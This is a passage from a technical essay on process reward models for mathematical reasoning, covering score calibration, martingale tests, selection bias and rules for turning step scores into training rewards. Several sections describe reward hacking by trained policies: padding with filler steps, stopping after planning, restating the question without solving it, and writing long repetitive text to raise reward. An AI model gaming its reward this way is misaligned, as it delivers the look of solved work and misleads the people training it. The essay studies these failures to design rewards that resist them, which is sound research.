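$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $C=0.99$, a success probability of 0.9 requires 2 attempts and one of 0.2 requires 21. If a system estimates 0.9 when the true probability is 0.2, it will stop after 2 attempts. At least one of them will be correct only 36% of the time, so no method of choosing between them can succeed more often than that.

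Park and colleagues used this formula, with a cap of 64, to set the number of attempts for each problem. With the original PRM's scores, the average was 1.04 attempts per problem on MATH500. A budget of one attempt requires a score of at least 0.99, so the PRM must have scored at least 96% of the problems that high before the policy had written anything. The budget was the same for all six policies because the PRM's input includes the problem and the solution but not which policy will continue it.

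As a result, accuracy fell to that of a single attempt. Llama-3.2-1B got 22.8% on MATH500, compared with 47.6% when the PRM chose the best of 64 solutions for every problem. When the corrected PRM set the budget from its 10th percentile, the same model got 46.2% with 64% of the full budget. R1-Qwen-7B got 85.7% with 31% of the budget, compared with 86.4% for the full 64 solutions.

The benefit was less clear on AIME. The corrected PRM rightly rated the problems as hard and assigned R1-Qwen-7B 96% of the full budget, but accuracy was 18.0%, compared with 26.7% at the full budget. The gap is about five problems out of 60, and it may be partly luck, because the full-budget figure appears to come from a single set of 64 solutions per problem.

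### An error detector used as a forecaster

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained this PRM to find wrong steps, so judging it as a forecaster of success may seem unfair. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that "PRM" can refer to either an error detector or a forecaster of success, and reserves the term for models of step correctness. An error detector should give a score near 1 to a problem with no solution yet, because there are no wrong steps to find. Park and colleagues call the overestimates "perhaps unsurprising", because success depends on a policy that the PRM has no information about.

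They also point out that ranking does not need calibration. A PRM that outputs the square root of the success probability still orders every set of candidates correctly, so choosing the best of 64 works as well as it would with the true values. Good calibration does not ensure good selection either. Park and colleagues found ReasonEval-7B fairly well calibrated from the start, but when it chose among 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, accuracy was 62.8%, below the 75.6% of a single attempt. The overconfident Qwen PRM reached 86.4% on the same task.

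The objection therefore succeeds as a defence of the PRM and fails as a defence of using its scores as probabilities. It also leaves open how much of the error a better PRM could remove. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. If $p_1$ is the success probability under the policy that supplied the training rollouts, and $p_2$ is the probability under the policy now in use, then

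$$f-p_2=(f-p_1)+(p_1-p_2).$$

Suppose that a strong policy succeeds after step A with probability 0.98, and a PRM trained on its rollouts outputs 0.95. The original policy succeeds with probability 0.7, so the score is too high for it by 0.25. This total combines the PRM's error on the strong policy, −0.03, with the difference between the two policies, 0.28. More training on the strong policy's rollouts would move the score toward 0.98 and slightly increase the total error.

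Qiao and colleagues looked for both parts in PRMs that score reasoning about images. Errors centred on zero when the problems and rollouts resembled the training data, but were much larger on held-out geometry problems. The scores were too high on average when a weaker policy generated the test rollouts. For a PRM trained on correctness labels, the first bracket also includes the difference between being correct so far and succeeding in the end. More training on those labels would not remove this difference.

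### Plausible wrong steps

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen PRM on PRMBench, a benchmark with a label for every step. The model accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the wrong ones.

They trace this partly to the training data. In the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1% of steps are correct, although only 14.2% of whole solutions are. They also blame cross-entropy, which fits each step separately. But cross-entropy is a proper loss, so a PRM that cannot tell whether a step is right minimises its expected loss by predicting the base rate, 0.731. That is an honest forecast for the training data, and with a threshold of 0.5 the step is accepted. In a set with more wrong steps, the same score is too high, and many errors are accepted.

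Their method, PRISM, replaces absolute scores with comparisons. It takes a correct step $a$ and a wrong step $b$ that follow the same prefix, and minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),$$

where $r$ is the PRM's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The human labels provided about 26,000 pairs. To get harder examples, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from the same solution and used them as wrong next steps, on the grounds that they come too early. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs. Training started with the easier pairs and moved on to the harder ones.

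The share of wrong steps the PRM accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Comparisons alone, on a smaller set of pairs, lowered the share of wrong steps accepted only to 61.1%, and the extra examples with the ordinary loss lowered it to 67.0%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to need both the comparisons and the extra examples.

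Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong answers is worse than rejecting right ones. They consider a judge that accepts or rejects whole solutions, of which a share $p$ are correct. It accepts a wrong solution with probability $\alpha$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\beta$. When there are many candidates and the system picks one of the accepted ones, the pick is correct with probability

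$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha=0$, this equals 1 for any $\beta$ below 1, so rejecting correct solutions only slows the search. If $\alpha$ is above 0, extra candidates cannot raise accuracy past a ceiling. But their argument considers each kind of error on its own, and when both are present, $\beta$ lowers the ceiling too. If the step-level rates applied to whole solutions of the counting problem, where $p=0.4$, PRISM would raise the ceiling from 0.48 to 0.55. The ceiling would be 0.58 if PRISM did not also reject more correct solutions.

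The new PRM also worked better in search and, in a small test, as a training reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with it scored 42.5% on grade-school problems, compared with 31.2% for one trained with the Qwen PRM, but it did worse on olympiad problems (4.0% compared with 5.0%).

The changes that produce these gains also make the score harder to interpret. Adding 0.2 to the scores of both steps in a pair leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't tie the score to a probability. The extra examples also change the target, because they treat later steps as worse even though those steps can be true. A PRM trained on them learns to give lower scores to a policy that skips ahead, and a reward built on it may favour writing out every intermediate step.

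### Scores that carry their own reliability

A score of 0.7 may mean that the PRM has seen many similar prefixes and about 70% of rollouts from them succeeded. It may also be little more than a guess. Li and colleagues designed a PRM, called BetaPRM, that outputs a second number to distinguish these cases. The first number, $\mu$, is the estimated success probability. The second, $\kappa$, measures how concentrated the PRM's belief is around it. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown probability, with standard deviation

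$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

With $\mu=0.7$, the standard deviation is 0.20 when $\kappa=4$ and 0.05 when $\kappa=100$.

The training data gives the number of successes $K$ in 16 rollouts for each prefix, and the main loss is the negative log-probability that the two outputs assign to $K$. This is a logarithmic scoring rule for counts, so it is proper. If prefixes that the PRM cannot distinguish have very different success rates, a wide distribution over success rates fits the counts better than a narrow one. Li and colleagues add a penalty proportional to $|\mu-K/16|\,\kappa$ to lower $\kappa$ where $\mu$ is far from the observed success rate. Because rollouts are noisy, the penalty also lowers $\kappa$ when $\mu$ equals the true success rate. The total loss is therefore no longer proper for the reliability estimate $\kappa$, and should make $\kappa$ too low.

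In tests on visual mathematics problems, BetaPRM chose one of 16 solutions, discounting those with many uncertain steps. Average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard PRM, depending on the base model. Part of the gain may come from the selection rule, which had two adjustable settings that the standard PRM's rule lacked.

The system can also use the reliability estimate to decide when to stop generating solutions. It starts with 4 solutions and stops if a cautious estimate for the leading solution is higher than an optimistic estimate for every other solution. Otherwise it returns to a doubtful step in one of the other solutions and writes new continuations from there. With one base model, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions, and accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points. When Li and colleagues replaced the learned reliability with $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$,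 which depends only on the score, accuracy fell and the system used more tokens.

Li and colleagues did not report the calibration of $\mu$. Qiao and colleagues later measured it and also tested their own design, BayesianPRM, which puts several scoring heads on one model. A separate network learns from held-out rollouts which heads are reliable for a given prefix, and a final adjustment shifts weight towards the heads with the lowest scores. The figures below are averages over four visual benchmarks.

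| PRM | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.209 | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.286 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.186 | 56.5% |

BetaPRM was less well calibrated than the standard PRM but chose slightly better solutions. BayesianPRM did better on all three measures, although its ECE of 0.186 is still large. Its final adjustment also generally lowers scores, which suits a policy weaker than the one that generated the training rollouts. For a stronger policy, the adjustment would make an accurate score too low.

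### The martingale test

There is a cheaper check that needs neither rollouts nor correct answers. In the counting problem, the success probabilities after the equally likely steps A and B, 0.7 and 0.1, average to the starting 0.4. They have to, because every success from the bare problem is a success by way of A or B. In general, if $V(h)$ is the success probability of prefix $h$ and $h'$ is the prefix after the policy's next step, then

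$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(h')\mid h\big]=V(h).$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Individual steps can change the value a lot, but nobody can predict the direction of the change from the prefix alone.

We can test a PRM by having the policy write many alternative next steps from the same prefix, scoring each one, and comparing the average with the prefix's score. In the counting problem, the values after the next step have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the average over 100 alternatives has a standard error of about 0.03. The steps must come from the policy whose success the PRM is meant to predict.

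The test also shows which quantity a PRM has learned. A perfect error detector gives the bare problem a 1 and then gives 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5, so its score falls on average. The scores of a PRM trained on the any-of-8 label also fall on average, as the previous section showed. Either PRM can predict its own training target perfectly, but its scores can't be the success probability.

Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a PRM that outputs 0.4 for every unfinished solution passes at every step before the last. At the last step, the test replaces the next score with 1 if the checked answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. These outcomes average 0.7 after step A, so the constant 0.4 fails there. If the equation holds at every prefix, including those just before the answer, the score must equal the success probability. The proof works backwards from the end. The scores just before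 the last step equal the average outcome, which is the success probability. Each earlier score, back to the bare problem, equals the average of next scores already shown to be correct.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied a version of the idea to the beliefs that language models express as they reason. They tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online debate forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each point from 0 to 1. They then fitted a straight line,

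$$\text{change in belief}=\beta_0+\beta_1\times\text{earlier belief},$$

and called the slope $\beta_1$ the Martingale Score. For a rational reasoner it should be zero. A positive slope means that stronger beliefs tend to grow stronger, whatever the reasoning turns up.

When a single model reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for contested opinions. At a slope of 0.10, a model that starts at 0.8 will on average move 0.05 further upwards than one that starts at 0.3. Random errors in rating the earlier belief would push the slope down, so they can't account for the positive results. On forecasting questions, combinations with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. He et al. did not find this link for paper decisions, and suggest this is because the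 decisions themselves are too noisy.

They tested models' stated beliefs, not PRMs. For a PRM, the slope alone would also miss a constant drift. If every score falls by 0.1 at each step, the slope is zero and the drift appears only in the intercept $\beta_0$.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, read probabilities directly from a model instead of asking another model to rate its text. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This result again concerns a model's own answers, but it suggests that PRM tests should examine early and late steps separately, since an average over the whole solution could hide early drift.

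### Scores after selection

Even a PRM that passes these tests can mislead once a system starts choosing prefixes by their scores. Suppose that 16 partial solutions to one problem each have a success probability of 0.5. The PRM's scores are right on average, with random errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. The highest of 16 such errors is about 1.77 standard deviations above zero on average, so the winner's score averages

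$$0.5+1.77\times0.1\approx0.68.$$

The winning candidate's success probability is still 0.5. Its score would average about 0.73 with 64 candidates and about 0.82 with 1,000, even though the solutions would be no better.

In practice, candidates differ in their true chance of success, and a high score partly reflects that. If the true success probabilities also vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top-scoring candidate has an average score of about 0.75 and an average success probability of about 0.62. Selection still helps, but only about half of the apparent gain is real.

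An ordinary calibration test can miss this because it pools prefixes from many problems. Across the pool, prefixes that score 0.68 may well succeed 68% of the time, since many of them belong to easy problems. If the 16 candidates were independent draws from that pool, the winner's score would still be accurate. But they all come from one problem, and the other 15 scores are evidence that this problem is harder than the winner's score implies.

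The remedy is to repeat the test on the prefixes that the search selects, using fresh rollouts. Reusing the rollouts that helped choose a winner would bring the error back. If a system picked the best of the 16 equal candidates by success rate over 8 rollouts each, the winner's rate would average 0.80, whereas fresh rollouts from the same candidate would average 0.5. Training a policy on the scores is a much stronger form of selection, because the policy can learn to produce whatever the PRM overrates. *EST-PRM* (2026) notes that calibration tests do not show whether text can be changed to raise its score without making it more correct.

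## Turning step scores into a reward

To train a policy on a PRM's scores, a designer has to choose a rule for converting them into step rewards. When the PRM only ranks finished solutions, a bad rule selects a worse candidate. During training, though, the policy controls the number and content of the steps, so it can learn to write steps whose scores give the highest reward under the rule.

### What padding and truncation earn

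Suppose a PRM scores the bare problem 0.5 and the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The policy can pad the solution by inserting two filler steps, each scoring 0.95, after the first step without changing the other scores. It can also truncate the solution after the first step, before giving an answer. The table shows the total reward under six rules, where $y$ is the outcome reward.

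| Rule | Original | Padded | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 3.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean score | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Lowest score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Last score | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Changes in score, added up | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Changes in score, with a final score of 0, plus the outcome reward | y − 0.5 | y − 0.5 | −0.5 |

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, any step with a positive score raises it, even filler. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't fix this. With 0.75 subtracted, the original solution gets 0, the padded one 0.4 and the truncated one 0.15, so padding and truncation now both raise the reward. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, describe the same problem in simulated control tasks, where bonuses that repeat at every step can favour longer routes and delay the finish.

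The mean is bounded, but padding still raises it whenever the filler scores above the current average. A solution of any length maximises the mean if every step gets the PRM's highest score. Gao and colleagues tested this rule, which they call length normalisation, on solutions they had edited by hand. Repeating the last sentence enough times made the edited solution earn more than the original. The same happened under a length penalty that subtracts $ck$ from the score of step $k$. If $c=0.05$, filler that scores 0.95 still adds to the total at every step up to the eighteenth.

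When the reward is the lowest step score, padding a solution can't raise it and truncating one can't reduce it, so each further step can only lower the reward or leave it unchanged. A difficult step that scores 0.6 caps the reward for the whole solution at 0.6, even if every correct solution needs that step. A policy can avoid the cap by stopping before the difficult step, hiding it inside a longer one, or writing it too vaguely to be marked down.

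On a finished solution, the last score is the PRM's judgement of the final answer, so it looks safer. On the truncated solution, the last score of 0.9 forecasts what would happen if the policy continued. But the policy has stopped without an answer, so its chance of success is zero, and the forecast is wrong unless the PRM's input shows that the solution has ended and its training included such cases. The policy can also inflate the last score by adding a final sentence that makes the solution look better than it is, although the padding in the table comes too early to do this.

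### Credit for the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum for most of the reward hacking that PRMs cause. They point out that systems which choose among finished solutions often rank them by their lowest step score, whereas reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, trains on the minimum instead. If $q_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the credit for step $t$ of an $n$-step solution is

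$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(q_t,\dots,q_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w.\end{cases}$$

Every step up to the weakest one shares its score, because each helped lead to it. Later steps get nothing, since they can't change the minimum. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues get this result by reweighting the scores and adding them up as usual:

$$r_i=\frac{\exp(-q_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(-q_j/T)}\;q_i.$$

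As $T$ approaches 0, the weight moves entirely to the weakest step. At larger $T$, the total falls between the minimum and the mean, and the incentive to pad partly returns. For the four-step solution above, the total at $T=0.1$ is 0.65, and padding raises it to 0.66. At $T=1$, the total is 0.74, and padding raises it to 0.80.

In one example from their training, the policy wrote three steps that planned an approach, then six that carried it out and made mistakes. Their PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. The unweighted scores summed to 2.54, of which the six solution steps contributed −0.17. When each step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later ones, the first planning step received 2.54, so training would make planning more likely and the faulty calculations less likely. With the reweighted scores at $T=1$, all nine steps had negative credit, and the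 first wrong step had the lowest.

This is a more sensible response to one failed solution, but it doesn't remove the incentive to stop after planning. Dropping the six solution steps would raise the total from 2.54 to 2.71 under the sum, and from −0.14 to 0.89 under the reweighted rule. A policy that happens to try stopping early would therefore learn to do so faster under the reweighted rule. Cheng and colleagues list planning without solving among the hacks they saw, along with answers of one step or none.

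### Paying for changes in a score

A different approach is to pay for progress. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a designer can add a certain kind of reward to any task without changing which policies are best. The method is potential-based shaping. It uses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives every state a number for how promising it is. A state here is a prefix, and the PRM's score can serve as its potential. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, give the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ as

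$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $R$ is the original reward, $a$ is the step taken and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. In tasks that end, the potential of every final state must be zero.

The proof is short when there is no discounting ($\gamma=1$) and the original reward is the outcome reward $y$. Over a solution that passes through states $s_0, s_1,\dots,s_T$, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

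$$y+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})\big]=y+\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=y-\Phi(s_0).$$

The policy does not affect $\Phi(s_0)$, the score of the problem before any reasoning. Its expected total reward is therefore its success rate minus a constant, so policies rank in the same order as under the outcome reward alone.

In the four-step solution, the first three steps earn 0.4, −0.1 and −0.2. The last step earns $y-0.6$ because the final potential is 0 rather than the PRM's score of 0.7 for the finished solution. The total is $y-0.5$. With padding, the rewards are 0.4, 0.05, 0, −0.15, −0.2 and $y-0.6$, which also sum to $y-0.5$. The filler earns 0.05 when the score rises, and the next real step loses that 0.05 when the score comes back down.

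The result holds however bad the PRM is. In the counting problem, the PRM scored the misleading step C 0.9, although the policy succeeds from there only 20% of the time. If it scores the bare problem 0.4, step C earns 0.5 immediately. The rest of the solution earns $0.2-0.9=-0.7$ on average, for a total of −0.2. Step A, which the PRM correctly scores 0.7, earns 0.3 immediately and 0 on average afterwards. Step A's total is 0.5 higher than step C's, which is the difference between the two success probabilities.

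The PRM can even change during training. Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when the potential varies over time. The terms still have to cancel, so the value added on reaching a prefix must be the value subtracted on leaving it. Under this condition, the best policy stays the same even if the PRM falls behind an improving policy or the designer keeps retraining it.

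Both the zero at the end and the outcome reward are necessary. If the designer keeps the zero but leaves out the outcome reward, every solution to a problem earns the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the policy learns nothing. If the designer leaves out both and uses the PRM's score for the finished solution, the total is the last score minus a constant (the fifth row of the table), which creates the same incentives as the last score alone. If the designer keeps the outcome reward but leaves out the zero, the total is $y$ plus the last score. Training could then favor a method that succeeds 50% of the time and ends with a score of 0.9, for an expected total of 1.4, over one that succeeds 70% of the time and ends with 0.5, for an expected total of 1.2.

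A designer can also take differences between checked answers, as Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *TACO* by comparing a model's answer before and after it uses a tool.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the total reward, and it makes no promise that shaping helps a policy learn. Suppose the training algorithm credits each step with all the reward from that step onwards. Under shaping, the credit for step $t$ is

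$$y-\Phi(s_{t-1}).$$

The subtracted score is for the prefix before step $t$. It doesn't depend on which step the policy writes, so on average it leaves the update unchanged. Shaping has no effect on algorithms that sample several solutions to each problem and compare their totals, because the constant $\Phi(s_0)$ cancels.

Shaping can still make the updates less noisy. After step A, the outcome reward has a mean square of 0.7, and subtracting the correct score of 0.7 reduces the mean square to 0.21. After step C, subtracting the PRM's score of 0.9 raises the mean square from 0.2 to 0.65. An accurate PRM therefore speeds up learning and an inaccurate one can slow it down, although most algorithms already subtract their own estimate of the expected reward.

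Larger gains are possible when the algorithm gives more weight to rewards that arrive soon after a step. The policy can then learn that step A is promising before it has ever reached 47. But this weighting also exposes the policy to the PRM's mistakes. Step C earns 0.5 immediately and step A only 0.3, so an algorithm that credited each step only with its own reward would favour step C. The correction comes later in the solution, and training may end before it has much effect.

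Müller and Kudenko tested shaping on simulated robots. A small model that can read images judged which of two camera pictures was closer to the goal, and they fitted the potential to these judgements. The judgements were often wrong but still sped up learning. They also capped the potential at 0.9 times the reward for reaching the goal. Without a cap, a state just short of the goal could have a potential as high as that reward, and the robot would get no reward for the final move.

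Rewards that lack the theorem's guarantee can also work very well or very badly. Wang, Tang and colleagues had a language model write bonus rewards for agents in small grid worlds. In a task that required crossing a gap in a lava field, agents succeeded 64% of the time without bonuses and 38% of the time with the model's first attempt, though results varied widely between runs. In a harder task with a key and a locked door, they succeeded 2% of the time without bonuses and 98% of the time with bonuses the model had revised in response to test runs. When agents learn almost nothing from the original reward, adding a bonus that might distort it risks little.

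### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to stop a policy from earning unlimited reward by padding. They add the resulting step rewards to the outcome reward, which had five times the weight of the step rewards in their training runs. Let $q_k$ be the PRM's score after step $k$ of a $K$-step solution. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and removes anything positive:

$$r_k=\min(q_k-\eta,\,0).$$

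With $\eta=0.75$, the original four-step solution and the padded one both receive −0.2. A step, filler or not, reduces the reward only if it scores below the threshold. The truncated solution receives 0, which leaves a weak incentive to stop early. With the outcome reward weighted at 5, the gain of 0.2 equals the reward from only a 4-percentage-point increase in the probability of success.

Delta pays for differences:

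$$r_k=\begin{cases}q_k-q_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ q_{K-1} & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K.\end{cases}$$

This looks like potential-based shaping with the sign reversed. Shaping rewards a step by $q_k-q_{k-1}$, the new score minus the old one. Delta uses the current score minus the next, so a step gets less reward if the next step scores higher. The four steps of the example get rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0. These add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. Padding in the middle of the solution doesn't change this total.

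Gao and colleagues prove that the reward from step $k$ onwards, for any step but the last, is

$$\alpha q_k+y,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the step rewards. They present it as an advantage that later scores have no effect on this quantity. But $q_k$ is the score of the very step whose credit is in question. Under shaping, the equivalent quantity is $y-q_{k-1}$, and the policy can't change $q_{k-1}$ when it writes step $k$. Delta thus gives each step a bonus equal to its own score, and the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell does not cover it.

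Padding can earn a bonus even though the total is fixed, because the reward for step $k-1$ includes $-q_k$, which depends on what the policy writes next. The algorithm counts that term towards step $k-1$ and credits step $k$ only with rewards from step $k$ onward, so the policy does not learn to maximise the fixed total. If it can choose between filler that scores 0.95 and a useful step that scores 0.6, the filler earns 0.35 more. With the outcome reward weighted at 5, the useful step earns more overall only if it raises the chance of success by more than 7 percentage points.

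In principle, the two methods work better together. If the designer clips the scores and then applies Delta, the bonus for step $k$ becomes $\min(q_k-\eta,0)$. With $\eta=0.75$, the filler's lead over the useful step falls from 0.35 to 0.15, and its lead over any step that scores above the threshold disappears. Gao and colleagues used this combination for their main training runs.

### Progress under a second policy

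If the PRM's score is a success probability, the change in score across a step has a standard name in reinforcement learning. It is the step's advantage under the policy $\mu$ whose success the PRM predicts:

$$A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s).$$

$V^\mu(s)$ is the chance that a policy $\mu$ succeeds from prefix $s$, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is its chance after step $a$. The advantage of that step is $Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantage function of any policy, strong or weak, can serve as a process reward. A policy that maximises the sum of $\mu$'s advantages also maximises the outcome reward.

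For written reasoning, this is potential-based shaping with $V^\mu$ as the potential. Before the last step, the change in potential is the advantage. At the last step, the potential falls to zero and the outcome reward $y$ is added, so the total is $y-V^\mu(s)$, which is again the advantage. Over all steps, the advantages sum to $y-V^\mu(s_0)$.

The raw success probabilities lack this property. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that in some tasks, a policy that maximises the sum of $Q^\mu$ falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward. This can happen even when every solution has the same length. Suppose a policy answers the counting problem in two steps, and the first either lists numbers or uses a formula. After the listing, $\mu$ succeeds 60% of the time, and the best possible next step raises this to 67%. After the formula, $\mu$ succeeds only 10% of the time because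 it seldom finds the right next step, but that step guarantees success.

| Opening, then the best next step | Sum of success probabilities | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | 0.60 + 0.67 = 1.27 | 0.67 − V(s₀) |
| Formula | 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10 | 1.00 − V(s₀) |

If the reward is the sum of success probabilities, the listing scores higher than the formula, and a policy trained on that reward succeeds a third less often than it could. The formula scores higher if the reward is the sum of advantages.

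In practice, someone has to estimate the advantages. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie bound the resulting loss in success rate by

$$2H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon}+\varepsilon_{\text{alg}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the estimates on the training data, and $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ is how far training falls short of the maximum reward. The factor $C$ is the largest ratio between how often any policy would write a step after a given prefix and how often that combination occurs in the data. If steps like C make up one in a thousand of the training prefixes, a policy that always writes one makes $C$ at least 1,000. The PRM's mistake there adds only 0.0005 to $\varepsilon$, but $\sqrt{1000\times0.0005}$ is about 0.7. With four steps the bound is above 5, which says nothing about a success rate. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that for language models $C$ can be as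 large as the ratio for entire solutions, because the last prefix contains the whole text.

A designer can avoid relying on this bound by computing each advantage as the difference between two scores from the same PRM and using the real outcome at the end. Errors in the scores then cancel, as in any potential-based shaping, but if a separate model predicts the advantage directly, its errors may not cancel.

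Setlur and colleagues do train a model to predict advantages, which they call a process advantage verifier. They combine its output with the outcome reward by giving step $a$ the weight

$$Q^\pi(s,a)+\alpha A^\mu(s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\mu$ is the prover, the second policy that supplies the rollouts. If the prover is $\pi$ itself, the weight equals $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi(s,a)$ minus a term that doesn't depend on the step. The update is then just a larger version of the one from the outcome reward, so progress rewards add information only if the prover is a different policy.

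This weight includes the progress made at one step but not at later steps. Including the later steps would bring the total back to $y-V^\mu(s)$, which again repeats the outcome reward. The method therefore adds information by departing from the form that the theorem covers, and it can mislead. For example, if a policy would find the best next step after either opening, the weight still favours listing over the formula once $\alpha$ exceeds two-thirds. Setlur and colleagues require the prover to broadly agree with the policy, which is meant to exclude such cases. Their theorem gives a minimum improvement per update, which grows as the prover's advantages vary more between the steps the policy might write.

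When the prover is very strong, its raw success probability is nearly as high after a restatement of the question as after real work. Policies trained on these probabilities learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. A restatement's advantage, meaning the change in success probability it produces, is close to zero.

The same distinction matters in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. If it ranks them by success probability alone, a step that lowers the chance of success from a strong position can displace one that raises it from a weak position. In one example from Setlur and colleagues, the search kept a step that reduced the chance by 0.05 and dropped one that increased it by 0.20. Adding the advantage to the score helps the search keep more varied candidates.

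The experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Beam search with the combined score was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion and 9-billion models ended over 7% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion model was the best prover for both policies. The policies soon became stronger than this prover during training, but the advantages computed with it remained useful.

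These gains are much larger than the 1% to 2% that Setlur and colleagues say earlier work had reported for PRMs in training. The outcome reward stayed in the objective throughout, so the experiments don't show what a policy would do if learned progress were its only reward.

### Conditional Reward Modeling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, set out to train policies without checking their answers. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), treats a solution as a process that can fail at any step. The PRM outputs $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is the first from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer, given that the earlier steps were sound. The probability that the solution is still sound after $t$ steps is

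$$S_t=(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t),$$

and the reward for step $t$ is $\ln(1-h_t)$. This has the same form as the textbook reward $\ln q_t$.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with $\ln S_t$ as the potential. The version that doesn't check answers has no outcome reward and doesn't set the final potential to zero, so the shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. Its rewards add up to $\ln S_T$, the logarithm of the last score. A policy that maximises this reward will also maximise its success rate if the PRM judges finished solutions perfectly, but it may not if the PRM is flawed.

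The formula rules out gains from padding because no reward can be above zero. If the example scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 are values of $1-h_t$, the original solution gets a total reward of −1.20 and the padded one gets −1.30. The truncated one gets −0.11, so stopping early increases the reward unless the PRM has learned to treat a missing answer as a failure.

The training loss has a small bias of its own. It is $-\ln S_T$ for a correct solution and $-\ln(1-S_T)-\ln p_z$ for an incorrect one, where $p_z$ is the probability that the PRM gives to the labelled first error. Without the $-\ln p_z$ term, the loss would be the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed. But $p_z$ can be large only if $S_T$ is small, so the extra term penalizes a high $S_T$ on an incorrect solution a second time. Suppose a one-step solution is correct with probability $p$, given the information available to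 the PRM. The loss is lowest at $S_T=p/(2-p)$, which is 0.54 when $p=0.7$. This preserves the ranking of such solutions but makes the score too low as a forecast.

In tests of selection and search, CRM was usually a little better than the alternatives. When a 3-billion-parameter model generated 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem, selecting the best one with CRM gave 56.6% accuracy, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary PRM trained on the same data. In beam search with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and 100 samples, accuracy was 64.1% with CRM and 60.1% with the PRM.

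The differences were larger when the PRMs supplied the only reward for training that 7-billion-parameter model. On MATH500, CRM reached 77.8%, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM and 76.0% for PURE. On the 2024 AIME, CRM reached 43.3%, the ordinary PRM 10.0% and PURE 26.6%. That exam has only 30 problems, so CRM's lead over PURE is five problems. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues added an outcome reward to CRM, accuracy fell to 33.3% on this test but rose on the other five, so chance probably accounts for part of the 43.3%.

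They also found that the ordinary PRM's reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the policy wrote long, repetitive text. This did not happen with CRM. They attribute the difference to the link between each step's reward and the final outcome, but the sign of the reward may matter as much, since CRM's rewards are negative and repetition can't raise their total.

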